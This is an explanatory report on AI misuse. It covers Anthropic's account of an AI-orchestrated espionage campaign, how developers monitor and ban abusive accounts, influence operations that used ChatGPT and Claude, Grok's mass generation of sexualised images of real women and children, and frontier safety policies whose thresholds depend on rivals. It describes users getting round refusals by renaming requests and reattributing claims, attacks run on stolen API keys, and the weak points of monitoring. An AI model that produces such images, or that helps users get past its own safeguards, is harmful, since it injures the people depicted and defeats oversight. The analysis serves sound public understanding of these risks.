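Some security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, who wanted to see logs of the attack and doubted that Claude had done so much by itself. Others argued that the AI agents of the time could not do what Anthropic described, and that a few successes in about thirty attempts did not make the attack unprecedented.

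The report offers little to meet Tentler's request for evidence. Anthropic published no internet addresses, malware samples or names of victims that outsiders could have checked against their own records, so readers have to take its word for the link to China. Anthropic also greatly overstated Claude's speed in its blog post, first writing that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

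The 80% to 90% figure is probably a fair indication of how much labour Claude saved the attackers, but a poor measure of how independently Claude acted. Anthropic said it had studied the number and timing of requests, but did not explain how it turned them into a share of the work. By a simple count of steps, a program that tries 10,000 passwords does almost all the work, even though a person started it. The people in this campaign chose the targets, built the system and decided when to go further.

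The low success rate is a weaker objection, because Anthropic disclosed it and a spy who gets into one government agency may consider thirty attempts worthwhile.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives more evidence about later cases. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and lists technical traces for several operations. One was a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had described one of the campaign's methods in July, so part of that account has outside support. In another case, a single French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, including organisations connected with European political parties, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. If Anthropic's account is right, one person did better in 2026 than a state-sponsored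 group had done a year earlier. The newer cases make it hard to argue that AI agents cannot do this kind of work, but they do not settle how much Claude did alone in 2025.

### What monitoring can catch

A filter checks one request or answer at a time, while monitoring tracks what an account, or a group of linked accounts, does over days or weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes this as focusing on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

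Monitoring usually starts with software that flags suspicious activity. Investigators then read the conversations, search for related accounts and decide whether to ban them. They may also share indicators, traces such as internet addresses and website names that attackers tend to reuse, so that other companies can search their own records for them. Sharing makes a ban more useful because someone banned from ChatGPT can open an account with a rival, perhaps one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers rarely keep to one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model.

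Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. Anthropic used what it learned to update its classifiers and probes, so monitoring also improves the filters that screen individual requests.

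Some of the most useful clues to misuse come from requests that no filter should block, so a developer that relied on filters alone would miss them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The same person had also asked it to edit status reports, which described a much larger set of covert operations against critics and opponents.

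Monitoring also helps when someone responds to a refusal by changing the request. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who used Claude to help run a local radio station as a propaganda outlet. The user had Claude score the staff's articles for political loyalty and, when Claude objected, gave the scoring a neutral name and carried on. When Claude refused outright to name real people as militants, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Each new request might have passed a filter, but someone reading the whole exchange could see what the user wanted. The first clue came from an outside research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary organisation.

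Investigators can sometimes act before an operation has had any effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to write for about 70 fake news websites that looked unrelated. Anthropic traced the sites to a single account through their shared hosting and removed the account before the sites had built an audience.

### Privacy, delay and stolen accounts

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning serious attacks. Monitoring software flags 90 of the 100, but it also flags one in every 1,000 innocent users. Investigators then have about 10,090 accounts to review, all but 90 of them belonging to innocent people. At an hour per account, a team of 50 would need about five weeks. The company could flag fewer accounts, which would protect more people's privacy and shorten the queue, but it would miss more attackers.

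Investigators can learn a lot about the users whose conversations they read. Anthropic worked out that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates in Hunan, and that one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another. OpenAI's investigators read about pay, hiring and firing inside a Russian influence operation. Few people will worry about these users' privacy, but the same staff and software can read the conversations of someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. A government can also demand the records a company keeps for its investigators, and a thief can steal them. Strict limits on who may open a flagged conversation and how long the company keeps it would reduce this danger while still allowing monitoring.

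Delay is a growing problem because attacks have become faster. In one case from Anthropic's September report, attackers went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A ten-day investigation would finish too late to stop an attack like that, though it can stop the next one. Human review is still worth having because legitimate security testers make many of the same requests as attackers, and automatic bans would often shut them out by mistake. A sensible compromise would be to pause suspicious accounts automatically and let a person decide whether to close them.

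Bans also work badly against people who use someone else's account. Companies that build products on Claude identify themselves with a key, a long code that works like a password. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the malicious requests with the real owners' traffic. Other attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks. Cancelling a key may interrupt an innocent company's business, and the attacker can switch to another stolen key. Anthropic says these keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

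Blocking a country has similar limits. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the operators of one influence campaign used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT.

### The influence campaigns of 2026 and how far they reached

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Both hid behind people or organisations that looked independent.

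The Russian operators secretly ran a research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for and carried out genuine research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. In Bolivia, a fake recording about an imminent water cut-off in La Paz drew an official denial.

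The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, from one to six. Content in category one stays within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories mean it has spread further. The table combines ratings from OpenAI's October report and Anthropic's September report.

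| Operation | What it produced | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Iranian operators, social media | Batches of comments in English and Persian | 2 |
| Iranian operators, articles | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets | 4 |
| Russian-run radio station, Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on FM radio | 4 |
| Russian operators, Latin America | Fake documents and recordings, and a research centre | 5 |

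The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranians but reached fewer real people. AI makes text easy to produce, but these operators still needed an editor or a radio station to bring it to an audience. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's earlier cases rated only one or two.

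A campaign can reach a high category without AI having made it successful. The Russian campaign reached category five through a story about a Peruvian school, which NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes. The operators said they had posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. At least one such event took place, and a member of the European Parliament responded publicly after a Polish news report. Someone could have emailed the schools without a chatbot. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their bosses, in which they also took credit for events they had not caused.

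AI seems to have made more difference to the Iranians. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. This kind of help is among the hardest for developers to block, because millions of people use chatbots to improve their English.

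Outsiders can check these findings more easily than the espionage case because the fake journalists' articles were public. NBC News found at least 21 of them, under four of the false names, at one outlet, Middle East Monitor.

### What the threat reports leave out

Google also publishes reports on the misuse of its Gemini models. All such reports describe only the people a company has caught, so an increase in cases may mean misuse is growing, detection has improved, or both. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. The cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with a hosted model, but not of how often they do it. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. That could mean the extra safeguards on those models work, or that Anthropic missed other misuse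 of them.

Companies also have an interest in what they choose to publish. Anthropic ended its 2025 report by advising security teams to try AI for defence, which is a service it sells. In June 2026 OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, on a debate in which it has a large stake. These interests don't make either company's findings false. Competition can also discourage openness, because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes the results will seem to have a bigger problem than a rival that hardly looks. Counting published cases is therefore a bad way to compare developers. Independent auditors with access to the records could compare them more fairly, though more people would then be reading users' conversations.

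Even if every developer monitored its hosted models perfectly, that monitoring would not cover what people do with downloaded models such as Kimi K3, which government testers found able to attack small, poorly protected businesses. The first sign of an attack using such a model would have to come from the victim's own defences.

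## Grok's image editing: a release with weak safeguards

xAI runs its chatbot Grok on its own computers, so it can screen every request and every picture before anyone sees the result. In late December 2025, with little of that screening in place, it made it easy to edit photographs with Grok on X, the social network it owns. Within days users had flooded X with sexualised images of real women and of some children.

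### The feature and its restrictions

Anyone on X can address Grok in a public reply, and the answer appears in the same thread. A user could alter a stranger's photograph by replying to it with an instruction. A single reply could therefore create and publish a sexual fake, which used to take four steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists these as finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private and publishing it somewhere else.

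Users had been getting Grok to undress women in images since at least May 2025. The Independent reports that on 29 December X gave its users a feature for altering real photos. Two days later, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok published about 312,000 images on X in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

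X relied mainly on the threat of punishment. According to TechSpot, an X spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Users complained that X had no check for consent and no way to opt out. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that Grok carried out even openly worded requests for terrorist propaganda, which suggests that xAI filtered requests very lightly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

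xAI then tightened the rules in steps:

| Date | What xAI changed | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December | Offered photo editing on X, free within daily limits | Sexualise almost any photograph in public |
| 8 or 9 January | Limited image replies from Grok's X account to paying subscribers | Pay, use X's separate "Edit image" button, or use Grok's app and website |
| 14 January | Blocked the account from putting real people in revealing clothing, and promised further blocks in some countries | Get images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits on X, and make sexual images in the app and on the website |
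| By 19 March | Limited image generation in the app and on the website to paying subscribers | Pay |

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that Grok's separate app still made pictures without a subscription, so users blocked by the January paywall on X could use the app instead.

On X itself, the changes made a large difference. About half of the images in Bouchaud's sample from late December showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). xAI did not announce its ban on revealing edits until the 14th, so the paywall or unannounced changes probably account for much of the fall.

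### How many images

Three groups estimated the scale of the abuse in those weeks. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports its figures.

| Estimate | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, labelled by a Google model, with 100 checked by hand | 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
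| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, labelled by two models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January, labelled with the help of an OpenAI model | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million; 101 of these showed children, which scales up to about 23,000 |

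CCDH's main figure has little sampling error, because a random sample of 20,000 images puts the share within about one percentage point of the true value. The estimate for images of children is less precise. The sample contained only 101 of them, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH labelled every image correctly.

The two estimates differ more because of their definitions than because of chance. CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, while The Times counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure. Neither measured consent, and some of the pictures may show invented people or users who edited their own photos. Bouchaud's data suggest that consent was rare. In 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok, the person replying had not written the original post, although that figure covers all requests, not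 just image requests.

Indicator reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours, but others give her figure as 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is almost certainly right, since The Times's total works out at more than 8,000 an hour.

### Rivals' tools and the appeal of fewer limits

Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images could also edit photographs. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* draws the clearest contrast with them by noting that Grok published its results instantly. It is harder to say how much stricter the rivals' filters were, because all three estimates cover only Grok. But public posting cannot be the whole difference, because in January AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website, where people make images in private, produced full nudity and sexual acts that Grok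 did not produce on X.

Anyone determined to make such pictures could already use a specialised "nudifying" website, so Grok made far more difference to people who would never have looked for one. The fourteenfold rise in images within days suggests that there were a great many such people.

xAI did sell permissiveness of one kind. In August 2025 it gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" meant for sexual content. Adult images of invented people are a different product from fakes of real ones, and X said in January that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Offering the first makes it harder to prevent the second, however. A company that bans all nudity needs a filter that recognises nudity. If it allows some, it must also work out whether the person in the picture is real, and Fontana's three human annotators sometimes disagreed about exactly that.

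The trend also brought X attention. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Two days later X began charging for the feature. According to an audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, the paywall made money from the feature without dealing with the danger. French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, but this remains unproven. The public record shows that xAI left the feature free for about ten days while complaints mounted and traffic grew. This is consistent with a commercial motive, but also with a tiny safety team that could not keep up.

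### How Musk and xAI answered

For several days, the closest thing to an apology from xAI was text generated by Grok. The text expressed regret for an image of two girls it described as about 12 to 16 years old, and many people took it as an admission. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to write it and that xAI had not commented. A chatbot will write an apology for almost anyone who asks, so the text was not evidence of what xAI knew or planned. Journalists who wrote to the company received an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

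On 2 January Musk posted that he "couldn't stop laughing" at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. When Britain's prime minister raised the possibility of banning X, Musk accused the government of looking for an excuse for censorship. On 14 January he said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", adding "Literally zero".

That denial covers only images of naked children. Most of the images of children that Bouchaud found by hand showed them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and these could also be abusive. The denial was already in doubt, because a week earlier Wired had reported on about 800 pieces of content recovered from Grok's website and app. AI Forensics judged that almost 10% of them contained photorealistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity.

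### Regulators, courts and app stores

Governments reacted within days, but most of the formal cases have moved slowly:

- Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. All three had restored it by 1 February, Malaysia after X added safeguards and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove some tools.
- In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. It also narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, because X had improved its age checks for pornography, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. Ofcom has to issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before it can make a final one.
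- The European Commission opened a case in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one called the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".
- French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February. Musk did not attend a hearing in April, and prosecutors said they would continue without him.
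- Irish police had 244 investigations into Grok images by March, about half of them involving child abuse material.
- Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.
- In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop the images. The city of Baltimore, three teenagers from Tennessee and Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, have all sued. One complaint accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails", and another accusation is that it trained Grok on child abuse images. In December Vergnolle still described both as claims.
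- Campaigners and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores. The app was still in service in March, when xAI limited its image tool to subscribers.

In January Britain said it would bring into force a law against using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. An EU ban on AI nudifying tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed the ban, since the Digital Services Act already required X to deal with the risk. But a rule aimed at the tool itself avoids a gap that existing law can have. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reports that the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom investigate X but not the company that makes Grok.

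### What ordinary safeguards could have done

Victims could see the pictures under their own posts and researchers could count them, so no one needed an uplift trial to find out whether Grok was causing harm. Developers who use iterative deployment are supposed to learn from harm this common and visible. But reports of Grok undressing women had been public for seven months before xAI released the December feature, and xAI introduced its main restrictions only after several governments had stepped in.

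Bouchaud collected the images on 2 January, labelled 20,000 of them with a small Google model and published the results three days later. xAI could have checked each picture in a similar way before posting it, as such checks were already cheap to run.

Data from Fontana and colleagues can be used to estimate how often such a check would refuse harmless requests. Between 19 February and 27 March, after xAI's changes, they collected about two million public Grok conversations, of which 50,041 contained an image from Grok that they could analyse. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 as sexualised images made on request. A person reviewed each one and confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the total. If xAI had blocked everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the confirmed cases and wrongly refused 1,117 others, about 2.3% of the harmless conversations. That is far more than the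 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newest biology classifiers refuse. But a mistaken refusal here usually just means that someone doesn't get an edited picture, which seems acceptable for preventing this kind of abuse.

Suspending accounts would also have helped, because nine of the 839 users were responsible for a fifth of the 1,526 cases.

Filters would still miss some abuse. Users often sexualised a picture through several small edits that could each look harmless, so a safeguard has to consider the whole conversation and the original photograph. The 3% figure shows that xAI's fixes were incomplete. It cannot be compared with the January estimates, because Fontana and colleagues counted only pictures that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise. The News International reported that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said that the people in them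 had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material remained on Grok's platform.

Outside pressure worked best on X, where anyone could check whether a fix was effective. xAI left the Grok app and website more permissive for longer. People can make images there in private, so outsiders see only what someone shares or leaves exposed.

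## Safety policies that depend on what competitors do

xAI restricted Grok's image tools only after users had done visible harm. A frontier safety framework should work earlier, because the developer sets its thresholds and safeguards in advance. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written into theirs that some of their caution may depend on what rivals do.

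### How thresholds lead to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields. A model at "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger.

| Field | High | Critical |
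|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
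| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 |

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores they chose beforehand. The internal Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If the model has reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, staff write a second report on how someone could use it to cause severe harm and how well each safeguard would prevent that harm. The group recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

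Models at OpenAI's Critical capability level need safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI named its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (discussed in a later section). As of 28 September, the company was still working on a framework for its newer training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

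### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 framework includes a section on rivals. If another developer acts less carefully, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only under these conditions:

1. Another frontier developer has built or released a system with High or Critical ability, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this.
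3. The adjustment applies only to the field in question, such as biology.
4. OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
5. OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
6. OpenAI keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI says it included the sixth condition to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety." That condition alone would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards sharply. If a rival stopped 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI stopped 95%, OpenAI could drop to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. The fourth condition would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. If OpenAI concluded that anyone it blocked would use the rival's model instead, almost any reduction in its safeguards could look harmless.

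Developers can now more easily confirm that a rival's safeguards are weak. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found many more universal jailbreaks against Google's and xAI's models than against OpenAI's and Anthropic's. To use such a result, OpenAI would also need evidence that the rival's model had reached High.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight this carried. The promise of public acknowledgement is therefore weaker than it looks, because a rival's carelessness could affect a release without any formal adjustment.

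The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The timing may explain some of the suspicion about the clause, which allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards but is not evidence that it has done so.

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This gives Google DeepMind more discretion than OpenAI's clause gives OpenAI, because it has no comparable list of conditions.

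### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise used to sound much firmer. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It would have to pause if those measures were not ready in time.

The policy had always let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, and Williams and Freund trace how these changed between versions. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to do so in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, more broadly allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government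 to act. By April 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had fairly similar exceptions, but Anthropic's was in a footnote to a policy best known for its promise to pause.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with three kinds of statement:

- **Company plans** are what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors.
- **Industry recommendations** are what it thinks all leading developers should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".
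- **Commitments related to competitors**, in Appendix A, apply only when rivals are in a particular position.

The difference between the plans and the recommendations is clearest in the newest text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans | What it recommends for all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
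| Replace the rare experts who could design new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong safeguards to more uses, and advise governments on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded teams |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong case that the systems will not do this |
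| Dramatically accelerate AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, and test its models' alignment and safeguards | Make a strong case that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's own chief executive could use the systems to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects its plans to satisfy its own recommendation for known weapons, but it offers no such assurance for systems that speed up AI research. One important recommendation is security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to promise this level of security for future models and now only recommends it.

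Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because passing every quick biology test didn't prove that a model was dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

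Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Its record of the changes (2026) shows that in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic had promised to show its complete risk assessments to all staff with ordinary clearance, but in July it reduced this requirement to at least 200 employees, with the rest seeing a version with some material removed. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current.

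### What Appendix A requires

The competitor commitments cover three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All the leading competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
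- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for accelerating AI research, the last row of the table above. Appendix A never requires a delay for models below that threshold.

In the first situation, Anthropic has to delay only for about as long as its lead. If it is four months ahead and needs seven months to make its safety case, it has to wait about four months and may then go ahead with the safety case unfinished.

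Appendix A also doesn't cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither commitment to delay applies, however dangerous its model may be.

If Anthropic thinks the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it still has to publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This duty to disclose has replaced Anthropic's earlier promise to pause in this situation.

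Anthropic says it will keep its protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever rivals do, while OpenAI's clause allows the company to lower its safeguards in any of its three fields. But OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the careless rival, and Anthropic makes no such general promise.

### The collective-action argument in numbers

Anthropic justifies the change by citing what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the rest continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

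The argument is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose that three laboratories each contribute 2 points of risk a year from misuse, where a point means one serious attack on average. The total is 6. One laboratory then introduces safeguards that cut its own share to 0.5, blocking 1.5 points. If *d* is the proportion of blocked misuse that succeeds with another laboratory's model:

total risk = 4.5 + 1.5 × *d*

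| Blocked misuse that succeeds elsewhere | Total risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Half | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| All | 6 | 0 |

The safeguards work equally well in every row. Their value to society depends entirely on displacement, meaning how many of the people they stop go on to succeed elsewhere.

In the worst row, where everyone who is blocked succeeds elsewhere, total risk stays at 6 even if a second laboratory adopts the same safeguards, because everyone the first two block can use the third laboratory's model. If the third also adopts them and all three block the same people, total risk drops to 1.5. Until then, the first two are paying for safeguards that achieve nothing. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and all three would gain from a common rule.

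Real displacement probably falls between these extremes. It is likely to be lower for biological weapons than for propaganda, because a weaker model is a poorer substitute in weapons work. Anthropic's decision to keep its biological safeguards unconditional is therefore sensible.

The displacement argument, that blocked users will move to a competitor, is a much stronger reason to think one company's misuse filters may achieve little than to keep developing a model the company might not be able to control. If a laboratory holds back a model that might sabotage its own developers, users who switch to a competitor do not recreate that danger there. Their business may help a careless competitor grow, but that effect is slower and less certain.

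For a model like that, Anthropic has to rely more on the claim that it would lose influence and research by pausing. Suppose, for simplicity, that blocked misusers give up. Total risk is then 4.5 if the laboratory with safeguards carries on, and 4 if it pauses and removes its remaining half point. But while it is active, its research and example might reduce each rival's risk by *r*. Carrying on then leaves a total of 4.5 − 2*r*, which is lower than 4 only if *r* is more than 0.25, or an eighth of each rival's risk. If its presence also made the rivals hurry, adding 0.1 points to each rival's risk, *r* would have to be more than 0.35.

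Nobody knows these numbers, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers some evidence that the influence is real. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices once a few recruits have done so. This is one executive's account, and companies may become interested in a practice without adopting it. Amodei also acknowledges that being the leading company makes Anthropic's example more powerful but speeds up the whole field.

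Williams and Freund argue that a pause could also bring influence, because it would be a credible signal that Anthropic considers the risks serious and might lead others to act together. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release would not have the same effect.

### Critics and defenders of the change

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has gone back on many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible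 for this.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. A footnote in the policy allowed the change, but Anthropic let many people believe that its promise was binding, so anyone who supported the company or took a job there because of that promise has a fair complaint.

The timing strengthens the complaint. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to show how it had reduced the main risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. It looks as though Anthropic relaxed the policy just as its models approached the threshold.

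Defenders see the same episode as evidence that the old policy worked badly. If crossing a threshold brings enormous costs or a pause, staff have a strong incentive to find that the model has not crossed it. Milder consequences make a crossing easier to admit. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic changed the policy partly because this incentive could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

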